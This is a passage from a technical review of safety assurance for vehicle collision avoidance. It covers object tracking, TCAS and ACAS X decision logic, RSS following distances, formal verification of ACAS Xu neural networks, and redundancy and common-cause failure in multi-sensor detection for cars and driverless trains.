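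Kapoor and colleagues extended AirTrack to several cameras in 2025 and connected it to avoidance manoeuvres, which is a stronger test. They estimated that the system could reliably track a six-rotor drone from 287 metres and a larger, winged drone from 525 metres. In head-on encounters, this left at most 13 to 14 seconds to react. The drone carrying the system kept a safe distance in all six flights with the intruder above the horizon, but came too close in four of the six flights with the intruder below the horizon.

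Six flights is a small sample, but 12,000 simulated encounters showed the same pattern, with violations in 10% of encounters above the horizon and 91% of those below it. Poor detection is the likely cause, since AirTrack's recall was also much lower below the horizon (0.36) than above it (0.59). A tracker can bridge only short gaps in detection, so it can't follow an aircraft that the detector rarely finds against the ground.

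Road trackers also do much worse in hard conditions. MCTrack scores 74.0 on the nuScenes dataset. In *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions*, Xu, Hedemalm and colleagues (2026) ran it on TruckScenes, a dataset in which half the labelled objects are more than 75 metres away, and it scored 26.6. Much of the fall probably comes from the detector, whose average precision dropped from 58 to 33.

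Xu and colleagues then added radar. Their filter corrects the estimated velocity using closing speed, which radar measures directly, and their tracker keeps a track going when radar still detects an object that the detector has missed. Together with a better association method, these changes raised the score to 33.3 and cut identity switches by 30%. The gain was largest beyond 100 metres, where the score rose from 20.1 to 32.8. In snow, the score fell slightly.

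Radar helps because it measures speed without comparing successive boxes, so a drifting box does not affect the measurement. But it measures only movement toward or away from the sensor. A pedestrian crossing directly ahead, as in Tempe, moves almost entirely sideways, so the tracker still has to estimate her movement from successive positions.

### Conventional and learned trackers

In a learned tracker, a neural network also does the association, and sometimes the detection and tracking together. It can use appearance to tell two crossing pedestrians apart, which a filter that uses only positions can't do. Cima and colleagues still prefer a conventional tracker because engineers can trace its rules to requirements and test each one separately, which makes the safety analysis easier.

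Learned trackers are also harder to test and maintain. Xu and colleagues note that a tracker that relies on the detector's internal features can degrade when bad weather degrades those features, and that changing the sensor usually means retraining. Testing a learned tracker also requires whole image sequences, which leaves fewer independent samples for bounding the rate of rare errors.

Conventional trackers can still be badly wrong. In Tempe, the software was following a rule as designed when it discarded the woman's earlier positions. When Osterburg and colleagues ran Poly-MOT with its released settings, it produced mathematically impossible variances. But a reviewer can read a rule that deletes an object's history and ask what happens when the object's class keeps changing, whereas engineers would have to test a network to discover that it had learned to ignore history after a change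 of class.

Some designs combine the two approaches. *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models* (2025) keeps a statistical tracking framework but uses networks to improve its models of movement and measurement. This method had the highest AMOTA score in the paper's own comparison. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) makes a smaller change, using a network to supply an ordinary Kalman filter with a position uncertainty for each detection. The second design seems easier to assure, because engineers can compare the network's uncertainties with its measured errors before the filter uses them, and can set a minimum variance so that no single detection counts for too much. However, a minimum variance does not make errors in successive images independent, so engineers still have to test the tracked velocity on complete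 sequences.

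## Deciding when and how to manoeuvre

The decision stage uses the tracks to judge whether a collision is likely and to choose a manoeuvre. It must act early enough to avoid the collision, but if it acts too readily, aircraft climb and cars brake unnecessarily, and people stop trusting the system. Projected-path rules, optimised tables and safe-distance formulas handle this trade-off differently, and a track that is accurate enough for one may not be accurate enough for another.

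### Rules on projected paths

TCAS gives pilots traffic alerts, which help them find a nearby aircraft by eye, and resolution advisories, which tell them to make a specific manoeuvre. To choose the manoeuvre, TCAS projects both flight paths in straight lines and looks for the weakest command that gives enough separation, as in the opening example of the two light aircraft.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,200 feet per minute toward a level intruder 500 feet above it, with 25 seconds to closest approach. If neither aircraft manoeuvres, the climbing aircraft will reach the intruder's altitude in that time. TCAS first compares a standard climb with a standard descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to react and the vertical speed then changes instantly, a climb at 1,500 feet per minute would put the aircraft 100 feet above the intruder, and a descent at the same rate would put it 900 feet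 below. TCAS therefore chooses the downward direction, then compares the commands available in that direction.

| Command | Separation at closest approach |
|---|---|
| Limit the climb to 500 ft/min | 233 ft |
| Stop climbing | 400 ft |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | 900 ft |
| Descend at 2,500 ft/min | 1,233 ft |

If the required separation is 400 feet, the pilot only has to stop climbing. This barely disturbs the flight but leaves no margin for errors in the track. A transponder reports altitude directly, whereas a camera system estimates the intruder's vertical speed from how quickly the direction to it changes. At 2,500 metres, an error of 0.1 degrees per second in that rate amounts to 4.4 metres per second, or about 360 feet over 25 seconds. An intruder that appears level could therefore be descending fast enough to remove nearly all of the 400-foot separation.

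According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS withholds its advisory when a track is highly uncertain. Doing so prevents some bad manoeuvres, but with camera tracks it could leave the aircraft unprotected much of the time.

The modelling that Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews follow their advisories. The two systems coordinate by radio. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". An intruder without a transponder can't coordinate this way, so the 62-fold figure does not apply to the traffic that cameras are meant to find. The 8-fold figure also depends on TCAS having a track of the intruder. If a camera system used the same logic but failed to track 10% of intruders in time, the reduction would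 be less than 5-fold.

Straight-line projection also works badly when people behave unexpectedly. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues consider the fixed assumptions in the TCAS logic a factor in the accident. Engineers have also added many special rules over the years, and these interact, so even a small change to one requires extensive analysis.

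### Optimised tables

ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table that gives a cost for each manoeuvre in each situation. At each moment, it chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest cost.

Engineers calculate the table from a Markov decision process, a model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. The model has four parts:

- The states describe the encounter. For vertical manoeuvres, they consist of the relative altitude, both vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
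- The actions are the available advisories, including no advisory.
- The transition probabilities describe what may happen next, allowing for random accelerations by the intruder and for pilots who respond late.
- The costs are large for a collision and smaller for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The calculation starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 10. Ten seconds before closest approach, the best available action has an expected cost of 310 if the aircraft are at the same altitude and 20 if they are already well separated. Now go back another ten seconds, to a state in which they are at the same altitude. Climbing gives a 90% chance of being well separated ten seconds later, and waiting gives a 60% chance. The expected costs are

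$$\text{climb: } 10 + 0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 310 = 59$$

$$\text{wait: } 0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 310 = 136$$

The table stores both numbers, and the lower one becomes the value of this state when the calculation moves back another step.

Some of the results are hard to anticipate. In a simplified example by Katz and colleagues, the best action just before an unavoidable collision is to issue no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would help. If two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still some time apart, it can also be best to wait until it is clear which will end up higher.

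In flight, the true state is uncertain, so the tracker supplies a set of possible states with a probability for each. ACAS X weights the costs in the table by these probabilities. Suppose the intruder is either slightly above or slightly below, and the table contains these costs:

| Action | Intruder above | Intruder below | 90% above, 10% below | 60% above, 40% below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 900 | 20 | 812 | 548 |
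| Descend | 20 | 900 | **108** | 372 |
| No advisory yet | 150 | 150 | 150 | **150** |

The intruder is probably above in both cases, so a system that used only the most likely state would order a descent both times. With weighted costs, ACAS X orders a descent in the first case and waits in the second. A descent is the better choice only when the probability that the intruder is above is at least 85%.

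This helps only if the probabilities are right. If the tracker reports 90% when the evidence supports only 60%, the system orders a descent with a true expected cost of 372, compared with 150 for waiting. This seems to be a danger with learned detectors, since even the best road tracker in the earlier comparison was overconfident.

The weighting method, called QMDP, also assumes the uncertainty will disappear after the next step. This is reasonable for random errors that average out over several measurements. But a camera's distance error can last for the whole approach, and waiting is then worse than the table's values indicate.

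### Safe distances for road vehicles

A car following another can use a simpler rule, because it only needs to keep a gap large enough to stop in. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, calculates this gap from worst-case assumptions about both cars. It also has rules for sideways distance and right of way.

In the formula for the gap, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as $b_{\max}$. The rear car accelerates at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. With rear speed $v_r$ and front speed $v_f$, the minimum gap is

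$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the response time is half a second, and $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 5 and 8 m/s². Then

$$d = 12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 - 39.1 \approx 41.3 \text{ metres}$$

The car adjusts its gap using the distance and speed in its track, so errors in either reduce the real margin. The last column of the table gives the speed at which the rear car would hit the front one in the formula's worst case.

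| Error in the track | True gap | Shortfall | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 m | 0 | No impact |
| Distance 5% too long | 39.3 m | 2.0 m | 4.4 m/s |
| Front car's speed 2 m/s too high | 34.8 m | 6.5 m | 8.1 m/s |
| Both | 33.1 m | 8.2 m | 9.0 m/s |

The speed error has a larger effect here because the formula squares the speed. For a stationary obstacle, the same 2 m/s error would shorten the required distance by only 25 centimetres. But the car would need to be tracking the obstacle from 80 metres away, because the obstacle's own stopping distance is zero.

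Engineers can compensate by subtracting the largest likely error from the measured distance and from the front car's speed. Allowing for 1 m/s of speed error adds about 3 metres to the gap. This is a small increase, but the method depends on a trustworthy limit on the error, which is hard to establish for learned perception.

The assumed braking values matter just as much. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap grows to 49 metres. Very cautious values lead to gaps long enough for other drivers to cut into. RSS can guarantee that the car won't run into the vehicle ahead only if its assumptions hold and the track is accurate. The formula doesn't account for objects that the detector missed.

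### Neural networks in place of the table

The ACAS X tables are too big for much of the hardware on aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizontal table for the drone version, ACAS Xu, still exceeds 2 GB after being shrunk roughly 180-fold, whereas a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. In one simulated encounter in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoided a near mid-air collision.

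A later version consists of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. The system chooses one based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network's five inputs are the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network returns a score for each of five actions: weak and strong turns to the left and right, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

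A network can behave differently from the table in situations between its training examples, and no number of simulated encounters can rule this out. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver of the same name that can check a required property over a stated range of inputs. It searches the range for an input that makes the network violate the property. If a complete search finds none, the property holds for every input in the range.

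With 300 units in each network, checking every case separately could mean up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex splits the problem into cases only when it has to, but the slowest property still took 4.6 days of computing. The paper tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is directly ahead, never output "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Held in all 42 networks tested for each version |
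| If the intruder is distant and much slower, keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a set limit | Held in 41 networks, timed out in 4 |
| In similar conditions, never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst action | Failed in 35 of 36 networks |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | Held in the one network tested |
| With large vertical separation, never advise a strong turn | Timed out in the one network tested |
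| With large vertical separation and a previous weak left, advise "clear of conflict" or weak left | Failed in the one network tested |

The last failure confirmed a difference from the table that had also appeared in simulation. The 35 failures were acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advisory. So a failed proof can mean the property is wrong rather than the network. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, which leaves a small possibility of an incorrect proof.

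Newer tools are far faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. However, eight of the thirteen tools in the main track, including the overall winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. An applicant would therefore also need evidence that the verification tool is correct, perhaps from checking its results with a second tool. The organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that other software can check.

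### From correct advice to avoided collisions

None of those properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. A turn that is sensible at one moment can become unsafe if the network changes its advice ten seconds later. Proving safety requires a closed-loop analysis, which also models how the aircraft move after each command.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out where each advisory would be safe and found thousands of unsafe cases in a simplified network. But in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved other simplified networks safe, as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. When they relaxed the limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

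Bak and Tran (2022) tested the 45 networks most directly, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every possible collision and worked backwards, one second at a time. At each step they rounded the possible earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on them, and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the command that led to the collision. If any chain of these states reached back to a point where the intruder was still out of range, the system was unsafe.

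The search usually found such a chain within a minute, and the collision also happened when they replayed the encounter without rounding. In the most worrying case, a fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving out of it. In another case, the advice switched from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision, as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the scale the network uses.

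Random testing would probably have missed much of this. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million random simulations. When the aircraft were converging vertically, they found fewer than one per ten million on average. Speeds also varied much less in the random cases than in those the search found.

They did prove the system safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers a version that rounds its inputs, so an aircraft relying on the proof would have to round them the same way. At 964 feet per second, the original system again had a collision. The networks were trained on an early prototype, so these results do not show that the standardised ACAS Xu table is unsafe.

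Later work has mostly addressed narrower questions. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed the closed-loop problem as a benchmark in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) proved that a system switching between five of the 45 networks avoided collision in every scenario tested. This is compatible with the collisions that Bak and Tran found, because the proofs cover only chosen scenarios with limited uncertainty about the starting position.

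*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network violates a property. These bounds are closer to what a safety assessment needs than a yes-or-no answer, but they require a realistic distribution of encounters.

In 2023, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to examine a different network. This network had learned by trial and error in a simulator instead of from a table, and had already flown in a test with two light aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises the results. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but sometimes failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance. It violated their expectations in five of the six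 encounter types they checked. Successful test flights had not revealed these failures, which probably occurred because the simulator had rarely produced such situations during training.

Christensen and colleagues run the network on every point of the original table's grid and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong, which avoids proofs about the network. In operation, the system checks the stored answers first and uses the network for everything else. For a simplified horizontal system, the networks were right at 99.65% of points, and the whole package took 4.76 MiB. A vertical system took 223 MiB, nearly all of it for stored corrections.

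The result matches the table exactly only at the grid points. Bearing has 41 values, on average 9 degrees apart. The system rounds each real bearing to the nearest value, whereas the original table blends neighbouring values. Matching the table also doesn't prove that the table is safe. The full ACAS Xu would have around ten thousand times as many states as each part of the simplified horizontal system, so its size in practice is still unknown.

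### Why these proofs do not extend to cameras

A network like those for ACAS Xu is much easier to verify than a detector, most obviously because it has far fewer inputs. Five inputs with 100 values each give ten billion combinations, which a computer running a million per second would finish in under three hours. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has more than $10^{30}$ possible versions.

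The inputs to ACAS Xu also have a physical meaning, so engineers can write "the intruder is directly ahead and closing" as limits on a few numbers, which they can't do for a pedestrian in an image. The system has a table that gives the right answer, and the laws of motion determine where each command will take the aircraft. For camera images, there is no complete table of this kind and no equation that predicts the next image.

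In the 2026 competition, the best tool settled 80% of the checks on networks that classify photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. On traffic-sign networks, it found counterexamples in 36 of 45 checks and proved none. Network size isn't the only obstacle, since the same tool settled all 18 checks on a network with 138 million parameters, some of which changed only a single pixel. The object-detection test used images of 52 by 52 pixels and a much smaller version of a standard detector, and it checked only whether small changes in brightness would hide an object the detector had already found.

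Cofer concludes that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify for even the most critical functions, but that vision networks cannot yet. This seems right, although it means proof is available where machine learning is least needed. ACAS Xu could use its table instead of a network if the aircraft had more memory, but nobody knows how to write a good pedestrian detector by hand.

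A proof about the decision network also assumes that its five inputs are correct. If the track places an intruder 20 degrees to one side when it is actually straight ahead, a proof about intruders straight ahead doesn't apply to the inputs the network receives. Engineers can partly address this by proving that the advice stays the same for all inputs within the track's expected error. For one encounter in *Reluplex*, no change of up to 0.025 in the scaled inputs could alter the advice, but a change of 0.05 could. But the advice has to change at some boundaries between inputs, and near them even a small track error can change the manoeuvre.

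### The cost of false alarms

Most encounters end safely without intervention, so most advisories from even a fairly accurate system are unnecessary. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 would lead to a near mid-air collision, and the system issues an advisory in that encounter and in 2% of the others. The crew then gets about 20 unnecessary advisories for each necessary one. Pilots call these nuisance alerts, because the other aircraft is real but would have passed safely. TCAS has produced more of them as traffic has increased, especially near airports where pilots keep clear of each other by eye.

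Safety suffers when pilots lose trust in the system and ignore its advisories. If they ignore one advisory in five, regardless of whether it is necessary, the 8-fold reduction in risk falls to about 3.3-fold, the same as if the system failed to track 20% of intruders.

ACAS X makes the trade-off explicit through its penalties. With a penalty of 1,000 for a collision and 10 for an advisory, an advisory is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of collision by more than one percentage point. In borderline cases, the designers therefore accept about 100 advisories for each collision prevented. Raising the advisory penalty to 50 would cut that to 20, but the system would issue no advisory in some encounters that it now resolves. Simulation and flight tests can show the effects of each setting, but they can't determine how many nuisance alerts are worth one prevented collision.

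Learned detectors add false alarms, which can annoy the crew and also affect the choice of manoeuvre. When there are several intruders, ACAS X compares the worst outcome of each manoeuvre across all of them and chooses the manoeuvre whose worst outcome is least bad. A false track on the left could therefore stop an aircraft from turning left to avoid a real intruder on the right.

On the road, the equivalent is phantom braking, when a car brakes for an obstacle that doesn't exist. The danger is mostly that the car behind will hit it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, and the front one brakes at 8 m/s² for one second before its system drops the false track and holds its speed. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by 13 metres. If the phantom braking lasts two seconds, the gap shrinks by 29 metres, more than the 25 metres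 many drivers would leave at that speed.

Waiting for more evidence prevents some of this, but the one-second delay in Uber's system shows how dangerous waiting can be. A compromise is to brake gently while the track is uncertain. A car at 25 metres per second that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 39 metres to stop, or 64 metres if it waits a second first. If it spends that second braking at 2 m/s², it needs 57 metres. Gentle braking recovers only 7 of the 25 metres lost by waiting, but if the detection turns out to be false, the car has slowed by only 2 metres per second. Gentle braking suits an object that is still far away, but for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the car has to brake hard at once.

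### What the decision stage needs from the track

A general requirement for an "accurate track" isn't enough, because each kind of logic is sensitive to different errors. The limits below follow from the examples above and are only illustrative.

| Decision logic | Main input | Most harmful error | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS-style rules | One best estimate of position and velocity | Wrong vertical speed | Predicted altitude at closest approach within 100 ft |
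| Optimised table | Probability of each possible state | Overconfidence | States given 90% probability are correct at least 90% of the time in every declared condition |
| Safe-distance rule | Distance and speed of the vehicle ahead | Distance or speed too high | Distance at most 2% too long, speed at most 1 m/s too high |
| Neural network replacing a table | The same quantities as the table | Inputs outside the proven range | Reject such inputs and handle angles that wrap around |

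The first requirement is very hard for a camera to meet. At 2,500 metres and 25 seconds from closest approach, an altitude error of 100 feet corresponds to an angular-rate error of only 0.03 degrees per second. Ghosh and colleagues allowed their camera system 0.9 degrees per second, about thirty times as much. A camera with errors that large would be useless for choosing between "stop climbing" and "descend" at that range. The designers would have to add radar, require much more separation, or use a manoeuvre that depends less on vertical speed.

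Every design also needs the track early enough to act on it. In the example above, the safe-distance rule works only if the tracker confirms a stationary obstacle before it is within 80 metres. An out-of-date track also overstates the distance to an approaching intruder, unless the tracker corrects for the delay. If the track is half a second old and the intruder is closing at 100 metres per second, the intruder is 50 metres closer than the uncorrected track shows.

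Engineers can check whether the limits are good enough by running the decision logic twice on the same recorded encounters, once with the true positions and once with the tracks. They then simulate both manoeuvres and count how often the track error reduced separation or caused an unnecessary manoeuvre. A small error in vertical speed can send the aircraft the wrong way, but a large distance error may be harmless if it never changes the command.

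## Redundant sensors, run-time monitors and fallback

The decision stage can't avoid an object that the detector never found, and no practical test can show that a single detector misses objects rarely enough for the most severe hazards. Engineers therefore try not to depend on one detector. They add a second sensor with its own detector, monitor both during operation, and give the vehicle a safe fallback if they stop working. These safeguards can also fail, sometimes for the same reason as the detector they back up.

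### The arithmetic of two channels

A channel is a sensor and the software that finds objects in its data. Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss one object in 1,000, and the vehicle reacts if either finds the object. If the misses are independent, both miss a given object with probability $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$.

Now suppose that 1% of the misses have a cause that affects both channels. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. It alone makes both channels miss an object with probability $0.01 \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-5}$, so the pair is about eleven times worse than the simple product suggests. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula for two channels with the same miss probability $p$:

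$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the channels always miss together. When $\rho$ is much larger than $p$, the first term dominates, and the second channel reduces misses by a factor of only about $1/\rho$, however good both channels are.

Two channels can miss the same object more often than their average miss rates suggest, even without a shared fault. Suppose each channel misses one object in 10,000 in 99% of encounters, and 9% of objects in the other 1%, which take place at night in heavy rain. Each channel then misses about one object in 1,000 on average. If the misses are independent within each condition, both channels miss the same object with probability $0.01 \times 0.09^2 \approx 8 \times 10^{-5}$, about 80 times the product of their average miss rates.

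The benefit also depends on how the system combines the channels. Suppose each channel raises a false alarm in one minute out of 1,000, independently of the others.

| The vehicle reacts to an object found by | Misses per million objects, if independent | Misses per million objects, if all channels share 1% of misses | False alarms per million minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels | 1 | 11 | 2,000 |
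| Both of two channels | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Any of three channels | 0.001 | 10 | 3,000 |
| At least two of three channels | 3 | 13 | 3 |

Requiring both channels to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but produces twice as many misses as a single channel. A two-out-of-three vote is a good compromise. When the channels miss some of the same objects, letting a third channel trigger a reaction adds 1,000 false alarms and prevents only one more miss.

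### Mobileye's argument for testing channels separately

Redundancy could greatly reduce the testing needed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper in which Mobileye proposed its safe-distance rules, aims for at most one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. Demonstrating this directly would take over a billion hours of recorded driving, the amount that 3.3 million American cars do in a year. Mobileye instead proposes using three subsystems based on different technologies and taking a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous.

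The paper assumes that two subsystems fail together with probability at most $cp^2$, where $c$ is a constant, so they don't have to be fully independent. The probability that the vote misses a danger or reports a false one is then at most $6cp^2$. With $c = 1$ and $p = 10^{-5}$, this is $6 \times 10^{-10}$, which meets the target. Developers would need on the order of 100,000 test examples for each subsystem instead of a billion for the whole system.

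However, $c$ can be very large. In Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, a correlation of 0.01 between subsystems with $p = 10^{-5}$ gives $c \approx 1{,}000$. The bound then rises to $6 \times 10^{-7}$, 600 times the target.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes a similar argument for Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. Weast supposes that a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel each fail once in 10,000 hours, and multiplies the two figures to get one joint failure in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could test each channel in a few months.

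This multiplication counts two failures as simultaneous if they occur in the same hour. It greatly overstates the risk from misses that last a second, but understates the risk from unnoticed mud on a lens. If each failure lasted ten hours, both channels would be out at the same time about once in 5 million hours.

Weast is right that having several sensors does not by itself create independent channels. Many systems combine camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the surroundings, and if that picture needs all three, losing one can spoil it. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company's camera channel and radar-lidar channel each build a complete picture.

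### What the channels still share

Fog is an obvious problem for Mobileye's vote. The 2017 paper argues that fog makes a camera miss objects but makes a lidar report ones that aren't there, so their errors differ, and the lidar's false reports would make the car slow down. This is only partly convincing, because fog also weakens the lidar's echoes from real objects. If the camera and the lidar both miss a stopped truck, they outvote the radar, the only sensor of the three that fog barely affects.

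Darkness is less of a problem because radar and lidar don't need daylight. But radar detects pedestrians poorly, so a system with a camera and radar but no lidar could miss someone in dark clothes at night.

Training can also make the camera and radar channels miss the same objects. Suppose a team trains both networks on boxes that people drew on camera images. A pedestrian too dark to see in the image gets no box, so the radar network learns to treat the pedestrian's echo as background. If the test labels come from the same images, the test won't count the joint miss.

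Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often small image classifiers make errors on the same images. Two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate images reduced the correlation to 0.58, while changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Each network trained on separate images got about 10.4% of letters wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1% of letters, but with a correlation of 0.58, both are wrong on about 6.5%.

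They also gave five networks views of the same three-dimensional digits from different angles, as a stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation fell to about 0.25. Training the networks to make different errors reduced correlation further, but strong versions of this training also made them much less accurate. These are toy problems with high error rates, so real cameras and radars may well be less correlated. But 0.25 is far above the 0.01 at which Mobileye's bound already fails.

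Proving that the correlation between sensor failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. To show that the radar misses only one in 1,000 of the objects that the camera misses, a team needs about 3,000 objects that the camera missed, and the radar must have detected all of them. If the camera misses one object in 1,000, collecting that many takes 3 million encounters, the same number needed to demonstrate a joint miss rate of $10^{-6}$ directly.

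A more modest claim needs much less evidence. If the radar caught all of 30 camera misses, that would show with 95% confidence that it catches at least about 90% of camera misses. Collecting those 30 misses takes 30,000 encounters, and the result supports a joint miss rate of about $10^{-4}$. A safety case could reasonably claim this tenfold improvement from a second channel, but a thousandfold improvement needs evidence that few projects will have.

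By the most favourable estimate from Gottschalk and colleagues, proving directly that a perception system is much safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion. At the lowest labelling cost they consider, about €0.78 per image, the images would cost €40 million to label if the channels were independent and €29 billion if they had that correlation.

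### Six cameras on a freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) apply redundancy to obstacle detection for driverless freight trains on open track, at speeds up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They set the tolerable rate of this hazard at $10^{-7}$ per hour, partly because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

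The design has three modules, each with two cameras. One channel in each module uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The two channels run on separate processor boards with separate power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train brakes unless all three modules report clear track, so any of the six channels can stop it.

The assessment has five steps:

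1. A fault tree identifies the combinations of sensor, software and voter failures that lead to the hazard.
2. Tests on a large set of obstacle images estimate how often each channel misses an obstacle.
3. A statistical test checks whether the two channels in a module are independent.
4. A Markov model, which describes how the module moves between working and failed states, gives the failure probability of one module.
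5. A final calculation combines the three modules.

They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, since published results suggested that rates below 2% were not yet achievable. A module then fails with probability $0.04^2 = 0.0016$. If the train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day, the hazard rate is

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

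This is about 300 times better than required. One module would have a rate of $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$. (Gleirscher and colleagues give $6 \times 10^{-5}$, which doesn't match their inputs, but both figures are far too high.) Two modules would have a rate of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and narrowly miss the target.

The result depends almost entirely on six cameras looking at the same track and failing independently. If all six channels shared just 1% of their misses, the rate would be at least

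$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.04 \times 0.01 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

or 330 times the limit. To meet the limit, the channels could share no more than about one miss in 33,000.

The evidence for independence is too weak to support this. For each test image, the method finds the pixels that each channel relied on, then tests whether the two patterns are related. Channels that rely on different pixels could still both miss a person in grey clothing on grey ballast. Counting how often both channels miss the same object would be more relevant.

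Gleirscher and colleagues recognise weather as a common cause of sensor failure, but expect the sensors to detect it. Dense fog produces successive images without recognisable shapes, and snow looks like random noise, so they assume at least one channel reports a fault and the train stops. Light haze is more dangerous because it can hide a person 500 metres ahead while the nearby track remains clear.

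The test for missed obstacle types also needs a very large image set. It draws images until every known type has appeared, then continues long enough to reveal a type that the network doesn't recognise. But a type that makes up one image in 10,000 needs about 30,000 independent draws for a 95% chance of appearing, and a type that nobody has photographed never appears.

The hazard rate doesn't include unnecessary stops. If each channel reported a nonexistent obstacle once in 100 hours, the train would stop unnecessarily about every 17 hours. Gleirscher and colleagues mention that radar and lidar could reduce the hazard further. Replacing some cameras with these sensors seems better than adding more cameras, because it would address the most likely causes of channels failing together.

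The German project safe.trAIn has worked on a fuller safety argument. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes this argument, which covers learned obstacle detection for a driverless regional train and the process for updating the networks. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies one method to the train's track detector, a network that marks the track's pixels in an image. In this method, engineers list known weaknesses of machine learning, turn each into requirements they can check, and collect evidence for each requirement.

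The track detector is also a possible common cause of failure. If several obstacle channels use its output to decide which objects are in the train's path, an error in that output could make all of them ignore the same person.

*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) reports 711 measurements of train drivers' reaction times and distances to obstacles, for different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. Obstacle detection could instead be judged against these measurements. This comparison may be easier to support than a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, but a system that matches drivers in controlled experiments could still fail in situations that drivers handle easily.

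### Checking the detector while it runs

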